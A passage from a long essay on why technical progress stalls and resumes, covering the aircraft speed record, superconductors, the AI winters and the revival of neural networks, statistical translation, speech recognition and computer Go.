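AI Impacts could not have detected a stall with this method. If a measure stays flat for a century and then catches up with its earlier trend all at once, the discontinuity is zero because the years of waiting cancel out the gain. The study therefore has no percentage for stalls to compare with the 32% for jumps.

The case studies contain some long stalls, and a few came straight after a jump. Egyptian builders raised the height record from 13 metres to 146.5 metres with five pyramids in about a hundred years. Nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, and nobody beat the tallest pyramid by more than 20% until the Eiffel Tower in 1889. A chart of building heights can't show whether later builders couldn't go higher or didn't want to. There is better evidence about why progress stalled in two more recent cases, aircraft speed and superconductors.

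### Aircraft speed since 1976

In 1976 a US Air Force SR-71 Blackbird spy plane flew at 2,193 mph, which is still the official speed record for a crewed jet. AI Impacts' data on airspeed end that year, so its study counts the one jump in the record but leaves out the fifty years since then without a new record. The jump came in 1956, when the record rose by as much as it would have in 19 years at the earlier rate of about 16 mph a year. If it had kept rising at even that rate after 1976, it would now be close to 3,000 mph.

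Physics does not seem to have stopped it. NASA's uncrewed X-43A reached 9.64 times the speed of sound (Mach 9.64) in 2004. *12 Experimental US Aircraft That Broke Unbelievable Records* (Kantor, 2026) lists the flight under the misprinted name X-34A. A small test vehicle without a pilot is far easier to build than a crewed aircraft, so this flight alone doesn't prove that a crewed jet could go much faster. But according to Altman, Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *Could NASA's SR-71 Blackbird Be Modified To Reach Mach 4?*, the Blackbird's airframe could exceed the plane's known top speed, and new engines might take it there.

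General Larry Welch, the Air Force chief of staff, gave Congress three reasons for retiring the Blackbird, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Air Force Tries to Shoot Down Its Own Spy*. He said that spy satellites had become better able to survive an attack, that the Blackbird was vulnerable to a Soviet missile, and, most importantly, that the fleet was expensive to keep. *Airframe*, from the Air Force's own Airman Magazine, adds that the Blackbird needed a special fuel and a fleet of tankers to deliver it, while the U-2, a much slower spy plane, cost less to operate.

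The Air Force had been paying for faster jets to get pictures of other countries' territory. Once satellites and a cheaper aircraft could do the job, very few customers were left for a faster jet. Cost and weak demand stalled the speed record, but reconnaissance kept improving.

Such a stall can end whenever someone decides to pay again. The Blackbird last flew in October 1999, but in 2026 NASA moved one of the aircraft into a hangar for inspection, and people familiar with the matter said the agency was considering whether it could fly again (D'Urso and Cenciotti, 2026, *Is An SR-71 Blackbird Returning to Flight 27 Years Later?*). That October, NASA's deputy administrator hinted at a revival (Aviation Week, *NASA Deputy Hints At Big Ambitions For Aeronautics Portfolio*). However, the X-70, an experimental aircraft programme that NASA announced on 4 November, is for flight below the speed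 of sound (Aviation Week, *NASA Announces X-70 Program, Promises More Coming*).

### Superconductors since 1993

The burst of progress in superconductors ended in 1993, when a copper-oxide compound containing mercury, known as Hg1223, reached 133 kelvin. That remained the record at normal pressure for more than thirty years, but temperatures under high pressure kept rising. Hg1223 reached 164 kelvin in 1994 at about 300,000 times atmospheric pressure. In 2019 researchers reported up to 260 kelvin in a compound of lanthanum and hydrogen, at about six times that pressure. *Evidence for superconductivity at 190 K in a pressure-overdoped cuprate* (2026) reports evidence for that temperature in a copper-oxide material, also under pressure. Whether superconductors stalled therefore depends on whether the material has to work at normal pressure.

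Low demand probably doesn't explain the stall in high-temperature superconductors. In *Researchers closing the gaps on high-temperature superconductors*, McRae (2026) writes that physicists have pursued resistance-free electricity in everyday conditions for most of the past half-century. They lacked an understanding of the materials. Copper-oxide ceramics also have a state called the pseudogap, and physicists have long argued over whether it helps superconductivity. McRae reports new evidence from October 2026 that the two compete. Without a settled theory, researchers can't calculate which compound to make next and have to rely largely on trial and error.

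The record finally moved in 2026. Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues describe the experiment in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (2026). They squeezed crystals of Hg1223 about a tenth of a millimetre across between diamonds, which raised their superconducting temperature above 150 kelvin. They then cooled the crystals to 4.2 kelvin and rapidly released the pressure. The crystals kept much of the gain. At normal pressure, the best sample superconducted at 151 kelvin and others at 147 to 149. When the team released the pressure at 77 kelvin instead, the crystal kept much less of the gain and reached only 139 kelvin.

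This is not a discontinuity by AI Impacts' rules. At 5.7 kelvin a year, the extra 18 kelvin would have taken about three years, but it took 33. The material is also not yet useful. One sample's threshold fell from 147 to 143 kelvin after it warmed to room temperature, and to about 140 after the team took it out of the press. Deng and colleagues saw a sign of superconductivity at 172 kelvin in another sample, but they have not managed to reproduce it.

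Of the two stalls, this one looks much more like the long pause that AI sceptics predict. Researchers wanted to get past 133 kelvin and no known law of physics prevented it, yet it took them a generation. They knew throughout that pressure could push the same compound higher. The 2026 advance came from a new way to keep that gain, at a time when researchers still had not settled how the compound works.

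## What stopped, and what continued, during the AI winters?

Jets stopped getting faster because few customers would pay for more speed, while superconductors stalled even though physicists badly wanted progress. AI has had two long downturns, and it isn't obvious which of these cases they resemble. Most accounts date the first from about 1974 to 1980. The second began in 1987, and historians date its end anywhere from 1993 to 2000 or later.

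Research can lose funding because a method has reached a technical limit and more effort would achieve little, because researchers made decent progress but promised far more, or because the funder now wants something else. Only a technical limit would support the argument that AI can get stuck on an unsolved problem, and most of the cuts during the AI winters had more than one cause.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

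The first big loss of support came before either winter. In January 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. Over the next decade US agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work, mostly because they wanted to read Soviet science. In October 1963 the agencies asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and in April 1964 the Academy set up a committee under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories.

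ALPAC's report *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". By machine translation it meant useful text that needed no human editing. It reprinted four programs' translations of a Russian article on space biology. One program gave "onion/bow" in a list of plants, because Russian has a single word for both. Another turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets", and a third turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics".

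These mistakes point to a real technical limit. The programs could look up a word's possible meanings but could not tell from the context which one was right. Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT, wrote that the field had reached a "semantic barrier", and that a machine would have to understand a text to translate it adequately. He told ALPAC he was convinced that fully automatic translation would become feasible some day, but that the field lacked the basic knowledge and nobody could say how soon that knowledge would come. His view is very close to the modern argument that breakthroughs follow no schedule.

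Early machine translation had also promised more than it delivered. The 1954 translations read better than those from ten years later, and ALPAC called the early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that the comparison was unfair, because the 1954 system handled only a restricted set of sentences, while the later programs worked on text that nobody had prepared for them. But this difference also explains why the early promise failed, since success on selected sentences had shown little about how hard ordinary text would be.

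ALPAC also concluded that nobody needed machine translation. A government bureau, the Joint Publications Research Service, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. It charged $16 per 1,000 English words. The Air Force's machine translations, which human editors had to correct, cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words and were not as good. The programs' faults mattered so much because human translators were cheap and plentiful. ALPAC wrote that its attitude might have been different if there had been a pressing need.

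Hutchins credits the report with ending substantial US funding for about twenty years. In a news article in *Science*, Nelson (1967) suggested that the report might give mechanical translation "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". But the decline had started earlier. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, and Harvard's ended in 1964. The Air Force, the largest sponsor, had cut its support from $2.0 million in fiscal year 1964 to $0.7 million in 1965, although its spending had fluctuated before.

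Some work continued after 1966. Wayne State University kept its project until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975, and the German company Siemens paid to revive the Texas project in 1978. Some feared that the report might also end support for computer research on language in general. In response, Pierce wrote a statement suggesting that the National Science Foundation spend $2.5 million to $3 million a year on such research, more than the agencies had spent on machine translation in an average year. Hutchins thinks the well-known $20 million total for machine translation is too high because it included computer equipment and loosely related research, and that the true figure was nearer $12 million or $13 million.

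### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In Britain the turning point was a survey by James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician who had never worked on AI. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, published it with four commentaries as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill had spent two months reading and talking to researchers. He approved of work on automating particular tasks and of computer models of the brain. He criticized the work in between, on general-purpose robots and problem solvers, which was supposed to unite AI into one subject.

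His main technical argument was about the combinatorial explosion. A program that solves a problem by trying sequences of r steps, with n options at each step, has n^r possible paths to search. With ten options at each step, five steps give 100,000 paths and 20 steps give 10^20. A computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further, so better hardware alone barely helps.

The usual remedy is a heuristic, a rule of thumb for deciding where to look. Roger Needham, one of the commentators, gave the example "To proceed from Cambridge to Edinburgh, go first to London". If heuristics cut ten options to two at every step, the 20-step problem shrinks to about a million paths. Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked but pointed out that people had to supply them for each subject. He therefore saw the intelligence in a chess program as human, with the computer contributing speed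 and reliability. He concluded that the general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever".

Lighthill applied the same reasoning to the most admired program of the time, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which was written at MIT and could discuss a simulated table of coloured blocks in ordinary English. He noted that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been only just enough for a slow conversation about blocks, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent anything much broader. Winograd later criticised the program himself, saying that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that SHRDLU never worked reliably even on blocks.

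The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that basic AI research aimed to find out how to express knowledge as heuristics, so it was no objection that people supplied them at first. He called Lighthill's doubts about large bodies of knowledge "almost an act of faith", because nobody could yet know how far heuristics would go. Donald Michie, who ran the AI laboratory at Edinburgh, complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading American researchers, whose country supported at least twenty times as much work as Britain. But Needham broadly agreed with Lighthill.

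John McCarthy of Stanford, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", answered separately in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*. He said researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had heuristics to reduce it. But he admitted some had briefly been too optimistic about general-purpose methods. He complained of a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes the fact without explaining what made it possible.

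Chess shows how far the combinatorial explosion can be limited. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking six moves ahead, counting both sides, means examining about 1.8 billion final positions. A method called alpha-beta pruning skips any line of play that one side would never allow. If the program happens to consider the best moves first, it examines only about 86,000 final positions and still chooses the same move. This halves the exponent, though the number of positions still grows exponentially with each further move.

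In 1973 chess masters easily beat the best programs. McCarthy had bet £250 that programs would do much better by 1978, and he lost. He thought master-level play would probably require programs that could represent the patterns and ideas human players use. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 without that breakthrough, about twenty years later than McCarthy had hoped. It used specialised hardware that examined about 200 million positions a second, along with a great deal of chess knowledge that people had built in.

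Lighthill's predictions have a mixed record. He wrote that recognising handwriting "appears completely out of reach", but a neural network was reading handwritten postcodes by 1989. He also reported a general view, which turned out to be right, that nobody would build a broad system able to learn and handle a large body of knowledge before the end of the twentieth century. He refused to speculate about anything after 2000.

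### What the Lighthill report stopped

The field's promises had made it easy to criticize. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, expected researchers to duplicate the brain's problem-solving abilities "within the next decade". Scientists wrote to Lighthill in 1972 that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s. Sutherland thought such forecasts had nothing to do with the merit of the work. That is fair as a scientific judgement, but a funding council also has to decide which researchers to believe.

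The funder's motives are less clear. According to an introduction to the *Lighthill Report*, the Council wanted an unbiased view. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), a column in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, that the Council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Edinburgh had also been pressing for an expensive American computer. If Haigh is right, the Council already wanted to withdraw the money, and the technical argument gave it a reason.

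According to the introduction, the report caused an almost decade-long "massive loss of confidence" in AI within the British academic establishment. Research continued on a smaller scale until the government's Alvey programme brought new money in the 1980s.

### DARPA's cuts and the speech programme

American AI depended heavily on the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which funds research for the US military. Haigh cites one account that the agency spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. Most of this money went to MIT and Stanford, without formal competition or any commitment to deliver particular results.

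Congress ended that arrangement for reasons that had little to do with AI. During the Vietnam War, many politicians worried about the military's power over universities. In 1969 Senator Mike Mansfield added a rule to the defence budget that limited military-funded research to work with a direct military purpose, and Haigh dates a similar law for ARPA to 1973. The restriction applied to every field, so an AI laboratory could be making excellent progress and still lose its grant because it couldn't name a military use.

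The best-known programme to end in this period was DARPA's on speech. From 1971 to 1976 it spent about $3 million a year on systems meant to understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and fewer than 10% errors. Harpy, a program that Bruce Lowerre wrote at Carnegie Mellon, met this target in 1976 with 1,011 words and about 5% errors. But it worked only because its grammar restricted users to a narrow range of questions about documents, which disappointed people who had hoped for a machine they could talk to.

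DARPA didn't fund the follow-up that the researchers wanted, so speech research lost its main funder just after Harpy had met the numerical target. Harpy could not handle free conversation, but the programme did not end for lack of progress. According to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, DARPA manager Charles Wayne restarted US funding for speech and language research in the mid-1980s and based it on shared tests that every team had to take.

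### Did the whole field shrink in the 1970s?

Haigh thinks that historians have mistaken the troubles of a few famous laboratories for a decline of the whole field. One of his measures is membership of SIGART, the professional society's special interest group for AI. SIGART had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what should have been the worst years of the winter, it had 3,500. Its membership grew by about 23% a year between 1973 and 1978, much faster than that of the society as a whole. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

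Haigh also doubts that Lighthill's report caused a collapse outside Britain, since it coincided with the change in American law. People at the best-funded laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so their experience shaped how the period is remembered.

Haigh's membership figures are good evidence against a general loss of interest, but weaker evidence about research itself. Joining a society is easy, and a member might be a student or a programmer who never published anything. Haigh presents the figures only as a first step, and they don't include total research spending. They also don't show whether AI systems were improving, since a field can triple in size while its central problem stays unsolved.

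### The expert-systems boom

Haigh has no doubt about the second winter and describes it in a later column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*. It followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist and wrote rules of the form "if these conditions hold, draw this conclusion". An inference engine then applied the rules to each new case. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the specialist what to change.

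The showpiece was XCON, which the computer maker DEC used to turn customers' orders into complete, working machine configurations. It started with 480 rules. Haigh cites DEC's boast that XCON and a sister program saved it over $40 million a year. Investors rushed to fund companies that sold similar software.

Governments also spent heavily. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build parallel computers that would reason by logic and communicate in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a pioneer of expert systems, persuaded many Americans that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless the government responded. In 1983 DARPA launched Strategic Computing, which spent about $1 billion over ten years on computer research with military uses, including work on a self-driving vehicle.

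At a panel in Texas in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale warned that excessive expectations of AI would "eventually result in disaster" (transcript published as *The Dark Ages of AI*, McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). He imagined that within five years Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation would fail, companies would lose interest, and researchers would rename their projects to avoid the stigma. He said some people were calling this scenario the "AI Winter". Popular accounts such as *This week in The History of AI* credit the warning to Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank. Schank was on the panel, but the published list of speakers doesn't include Minsky.

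McDermott called his worst case unlikely, but most of it happened. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned the self-driving vehicle. According to Roland and Shiman's history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (2002), DARPA's leaders "elected simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" and turned to fast numerical computing instead. Reagan-era budget cuts contributed, as did the programme's founding assumption that existing methods for vision and language mainly needed better hardware.

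### Expert systems, Lisp machines and the Fifth Generation

Expert systems had a serious technical limit that researchers call brittleness: they worked within their rules but had no common sense to fall back on. A medical program might have hundreds of rules about infections but none for recognising a patient's age of 200 as a typing error. Doug Lenat's Cyc project tried to supply everyday knowledge by hand, which he estimated would take about 2,000 person-years. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules, but Haigh reports that Lenat's larger vision never materialised.

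Expert systems were also hard to maintain. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its own. Even if each cost $100,000 a year, the total would have been about $6 million, far less than the savings DEC advertised. So expert systems could still save money for a company with one very large, well-defined task. Most other customers found that software meant to replace scarce experts required them to hire scarce experts of another kind. Haigh contrasts expert systems with relational databases, which also went from a disputed research idea to a start-up product in those years, but became standard in almost every large company.

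The Lisp-machine market collapsed for a different reason. Lisp was the main programming language of American AI, and it ran slowly on ordinary computers. Two MIT spin-offs, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold expensive workstations with processors designed for it. By about 1987, cheaper general-purpose workstations could run Lisp well enough. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year, and Symbolics followed in 1993. Both companies failed because general-purpose computers had improved so quickly, and their failure is hardly evidence of a technical limit on AI.

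Japan's government funded the Fifth Generation project for the full ten years, at a cost of roughly $400 million, although McDermott had imagined it pulling out early. Engineers built working parallel computers that drew logical inferences very quickly, but the project came nowhere near machines that could converse. Companies had little use for the special hardware, again because ordinary computers were catching up, and in 1992 the government offered the software free to anyone. The hardware goals were ambitious but reachable. However, nobody knew how to get from fast inference to understanding language, and in this respect the project ran into the same barrier as the translators of the 1960s.

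The second winter was long. By 2010, mentions of artificial intelligence in books had fallen to less than a third of their peak, and no AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010. But Haigh warns that the winter may have been mainly American and British. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### Results from the winter years

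Researchers produced some of AI's best-known results during the downturns.

| Year | Result |
|---|---|
| 1979 | Mycin, a Stanford expert system, recommends treatments for meningitis that outside specialists rate at least as highly as those of human doctors |
| 1979 | The Stanford Cart, a camera-guided robot, crosses a room full of chairs unaided in about five hours |
| 1979 | Hans Berliner's program BKG 9.8 beats the world backgammon champion, with some luck from the dice |
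| 1989 | A neural network at Bell Labs reads handwritten postcodes |
| 1992 | IBM's TD-Gammon reaches expert level at backgammon by playing against itself |
| 1995 | Carnegie Mellon's Navlab 5 steers itself for 98% of a drive across the United States |
| 1996 | The program EQP proves the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra from the 1930s |
| 1997 | Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess |

Some of these grew out of programmes that had supposedly failed. For instance, DARPA's abandoned vehicle project had paid for earlier Navlab research at Carnegie Mellon. According to the summary of a third column by Haigh, *Between the Booms*, AI became more varied in the second winter because a loss of faith in the dominant approaches made room for new ones. Researchers called much of this work machine learning or pattern recognition instead of AI, so a count of the words "artificial intelligence"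 would miss it.

The table also supports part of Lighthill's case. Every program in it did one narrow job and could not have done any of the other programs' jobs.

### Technical limits and the timing of the cuts

The technical limits behind these episodes were real, but they had also existed during the good years, so they can't explain why funding collapsed in a particular year. Translation programs could not tell whether the Russian word *luk* meant "onion" or "bow" in 1964 any better than in 1954, and researchers knew about the combinatorial explosion long before Lighthill wrote about it. The timing depended more on when predicted results were due and when governments changed their priorities. AI winters and booms are therefore poor evidence of whether the technology has just reached a limit.

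The 1980s are more informative because funding returned. DARPA provided $1 billion, Japan provided some $400 million, and private investment surged. This money led to useful products and better hardware, but the programs remained narrow, and people still had to write in most of the programs' knowledge. If a shortage of funds had been the main obstacle in the 1970s, the new money should have brought general-purpose AI much closer. There seems to have been a true blockage that money could not remove within a decade.

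However, the blockage was in one family of methods, programs that followed hand-written rules, which received most of the money. In her widely used 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich gave two sentences to networks that learn from a random starting point, and wrote that none had met "with any degree of success". Networks of that kind later overcame much of the difficulty with language by learning from examples. The spending of the 1980s thoroughly tested hand-written rules but barely tested neural networks. More money for neural networks probably would not have brought today's results at the time, because the computers of 1985 were far too slow to train anything close to a modern model.

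## How did stalled lines of AI research start moving again?

Neural networks first stalled because nobody in the 1960s knew how to train one with more than one adjustable layer, not because computers were slow. It took about twenty years for a training method to catch on. Work on machine translation, speech recognition and the board game Go also stalled for long periods. For each, we can compare what researchers blamed at the time with what eventually got the work moving.

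### Perceptrons and XOR

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell built the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort simple images. Its output unit multiplied each input by a weight, added the results, and gave 1 if the sum exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. Rosenblatt proved that if some set of weights could do a task, his training rule would find such a set after a finite number of corrections.

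For some tasks no such choice exists. The simplest is exclusive-or (XOR), where the unit must output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. With both inputs off, the sum is 0 and the unit must stay off, so t is at least 0. The unit must turn on for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed t. But then w₁ + w₂ also exceeds t, and the unit wrongly turns on when both inputs are on.

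On a graph, the four combinations of inputs are the corners of a square. A single unit divides the square with a straight line and outputs 1 on one side and 0 on the other. XOR is 1 at two diagonally opposite corners and 0 at the other two, and no straight line can separate those pairs.

The remedy is a hidden unit, which sits between the inputs and the output. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) describes a network that needs only one. The hidden unit turns on when the inputs add up to more than 1.5. The output unit adds both inputs, subtracts twice the hidden unit's value, and turns on if the result is more than 0.5.

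| Inputs | Hidden unit | Sum at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

A single unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two inputs, and XOR is one of the two exceptions. But with four inputs it can compute only 1,882 of 65,536 functions, or about 3%, and with five about 0.002%.

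Researchers knew about this limit and its remedy years before the book that made the limit famous. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) quotes a 1961 review that used XOR as its example, recommended extra layers, and said that nobody had found a general way to train them. The training rule can compare the network's output with the right answer, but there is no right answer for a hidden unit. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford worked on the problem for several years. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried" without success, and in the mid-1960s he moved to adaptive antennas and signal processing.

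Perceptron research had therefore begun to stall by about 1965. *Perceptrons*, which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published in 1969, helped to keep people away from it. They proved, for example, that a perceptron can't tell whether the number of lit points in an image is odd or even unless at least one of its units connects to every point. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied that people can't see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either.

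The theorems in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* covered networks with one adjustable layer. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to deeper networks was "sterile", and they called it an important problem to find out whether they were right. Popular histories often overstate these results by treating the book as a proof that neural networks could not work.

### Backpropagation

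They turned out to be wrong. Rumelhart and colleagues described a method called backpropagation in 1985 and published it in a widely read book in 1986. It starts by replacing the threshold with a smooth curve, such as the sigmoid function σ. A threshold unit jumps from 0 to 1, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect on the output, and you can't tell whether to raise or lower the weight. With a smooth unit, every small change makes the error slightly larger or smaller, and you can use calculus to work out by how much.

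For an output unit, the error signal is

δ = (target − output) × slope

where the slope is how steeply the unit's curve rises at that point. For a hidden unit, the method takes the error signals of the units it feeds, multiplies each by the weight of the connection, adds them up, and multiplies by the hidden unit's own slope. It then changes each weight in proportion to δ and to the signal that came in along that connection.

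A sigmoid unit with output o has slope o(1 − o). Suppose the output is 0.6 and should be 0. Then the unit's δ, which is its error times its slope, is −0.6 × 0.24, or −0.144. A hidden unit with output 0.5, connected to it by a weight of 1, has a δ of 0.25 × −0.144, or −0.036. The same step can then use the hidden unit's δ to calculate δ for the layer before it.

Minsky and others expected training by such small steps to get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes the error worse even though a much better solution exists elsewhere. No theorem rules this out, but Rumelhart and colleagues found that it seldom mattered in their simulations. They trained one network on 20 short sequences of symbols, going through the set 260 times. It then completed four out of five new sequences correctly, and all five when they repeated the training from different starting weights.

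The field may not have spent those twenty years waiting for a discovery. David Parker and Yann LeCun arrived at similar methods in 1985, and Paul Werbos had worked one out at Harvard in the early 1970s. Werbos told Olazaran that he took it to Minsky in about 1970, and that Minsky called it unpromising. His thesis committee wasn't impressed either, so he applied the method to political forecasting. This is Werbos's account, but Minsky also told Olazaran that he remembered the idea and hadn't thought it practical.

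Minsky and Papert later disagreed about whether the computers of 1970 could have run backpropagation. Papert said the experiments of the 1980s were so small that anyone could have done them in 1970. Minsky said the method typically took 100,000 repetitions, and the computers had perhaps been too slow and expensive. Both could be right, since learning XOR takes almost no computing but training a useful network takes a great deal. A commenter on the essay *The Perceptron Controversy* argues that special-purpose hardware would not have helped, because so many parallel connections would have needed a larger area of silicon than anyone could afford.

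### The second stall and 2012

Backpropagation made neural networks popular again for about ten years. The networks read handwritten digits well, but those with many layers trained badly. The slope of a sigmoid is never more than 0.25, so with weights of about 1, an error signal that passes back through ten layers shrinks to less than a millionth of its size. From the mid-1990s many researchers concluded that deep networks were impractical and moved to methods such as support vector machines, which have only one optimum and so can't get stuck in a worse one.

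The turning point was AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Each program could make five guesses about each photograph, and AlexNet missed the right label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

AlexNet's basic design was 23 years old. Like the Bell Labs postcode reader of 1989, it was a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors at every position in an image. But the postcode reader had about 10,000 adjustable weights and learned from some 7,300 digits, while AlexNet had 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million photographs. Other researchers had collected the photographs from the web and paid online workers to label them.

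Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ calculations, which two graphics chips made for video games completed in under a week. A 1995 workstation doing 100 million calculations a second would have needed about 150 years, and the fastest supercomputer of 1995 about a month. Both were too slow for anyone to have developed the method by trial and error.

Krizhevsky and colleagues also used some newer techniques. One was a simpler kind of unit that shrinks the error signal less. Another, called dropout, switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. These techniques mattered, but they were modest changes to a method researchers already had.

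### Machine translation without a theory of meaning

After ALPAC's report in 1966, translation programs continued to use hand-written rules, and some came into regular use. The US Air Force used Systran from 1970, and Météo translated Canadian weather bulletins from 1977. Weather bulletins have a small vocabulary and repeat the same few kinds of sentence, so a program can translate them with little knowledge of the world.

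The next advance came from speech researchers at IBM. In 1990 Peter Brown and colleagues proposed translating a French sentence f by choosing the English sentence e that makes

P(e) × P(f given e)

as large as possible. P(e) is how likely the sentence is as English, and the other term is how likely a translator would be to produce f from it. They estimated both from the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages.

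This helps with the Russian word *luk*, which the programs that ALPAC tested had failed to handle. If *luk* appears in a list next to carrots, the second term hardly distinguishes "onions" from "bows". But "carrots and onions" is far more common in English than "carrots and bows", so the first term lets the program choose "onions" without needing a definition of an onion.

In an early test, just under half of the program's translations of 73 sentences were acceptable. Warren Weaver, an American mathematician, had suggested a statistical approach in 1949, but critics had raised theoretical objections. Brown and colleagues at IBM thought that weak computers and a lack of machine-readable text, rather than those objections, had kept anyone from doing this earlier. Computers had become about 100,000 times faster since 1950.

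Google launched its own statistical translator sixteen years later, in 2006, replacing the Systran software it had been using. These systems translated short phrases well but had trouble keeping long sentences coherent. Neural networks, which take in the whole sentence, eventually did better. Researchers compare systems by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones. On a standard English-to-French test, the best statistical system of 2014 scored 37.0. A neural system from Google scored 34.8 that year, and in 2017 the first transformer scored 41.8.

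In 2014, neural translation looked weaker than the older method, judging by its score. In 2016, Google switched several languages to a neural system after human raters found that it made about 60% fewer errors than the old one.

### Speech recognition

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing or added words as a share of the words spoken. IBM's error rate on recorded telephone conversations fell from 43% in 1995 to about 15% in 2004. Systems of the same type had barely improved on that by 2011.

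These speech recognition systems used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a sequence of sounds that the computer can't observe directly and works out the most probable words from the recording. A separate statistical model scored how well each short slice of audio matched each sound. Researchers kept refining this model and collecting more recordings, but each gain took more work than the last.

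In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft kept the chain but replaced the scoring model with a deep neural network. They trained both versions on the same 309 hours of speech, and the error rate on a fairly hard set of calls dropped from 27.4% to 18.5%. More data could have ended this plateau too, but the older method needed about 2,000 hours of speech, over six times as much, to do as well.

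By October 2016 Microsoft's error rate was 5.9%, the same as the professional transcribers it tested. IBM then measured a 5.1% error rate for careful human transcribers, and Microsoft matched it in August 2017. The plateau had lasted about seven years, and reaching human level on this test took only about six more.

### Computer Go

The method that had worked for chess worked poorly for Go. A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with 35 in chess, so the number of possible move sequences grows much faster. A chess program can also judge a position roughly by counting pieces, but Go has no such shortcut, so programmers spent years writing rules to imitate the judgement of good players.

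This had achieved little by 1998. In Go, the weaker player may start with extra stones on the board as a handicap, and an ordinary beginner rarely gets more than nine. That year Martin Müller, a strong amateur, gave one of the best programs 29 stones and still won, though he wrote Go programs himself and knew how to exploit their weaknesses.

Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone brought the change in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a move, the program plays the game out to the end many times, largely at random, and counts how often it wins. It then spends more of its time on moves that look good, without giving up too early on moves it has hardly tried. A common rule, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published that year, is to try next the move with the highest value of

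w/n + c√(ln N / n)

Here n is how often the program has tried the move, w is how many of those games the program won, N is the total number of games, and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose c is 1 and the program has played 100 games. Move A has won 54 of its 90 games and scores 0.60 + 0.23 = 0.83. Move B has won 5 of its 10 games and scores 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18. The program tries B next, although A has the better record, because ten games give little evidence about B.

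In 2008 a program of this kind beat a professional with a nine-stone handicap, and in 2013 Crazy Stone beat one with only four stones. Progress then seemed to slow. In May 2014 Coulom guessed that a program might need another ten years to beat a top professional without a handicap.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one in March 2016. It kept the tree search from earlier Go programs and added two deep networks, one to suggest promising moves and one to estimate who was winning. It learned first from about 30 million positions in human games and then by playing against itself. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and, after three days of self-play, won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

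### Cyc, which never took off

These lines of research all recovered, which is partly why people still discuss them. Doug Lenat's Cyc is the best-documented case of one that did not. It grew out of the stall of AM, a program Lenat wrote in 1976 that explored mathematics with about 250 rules of thumb. AM rediscovered prime numbers but then stopped producing interesting results. Lenat concluded that a program first needed a broad stock of everyday knowledge, and he began Cyc in 1984.

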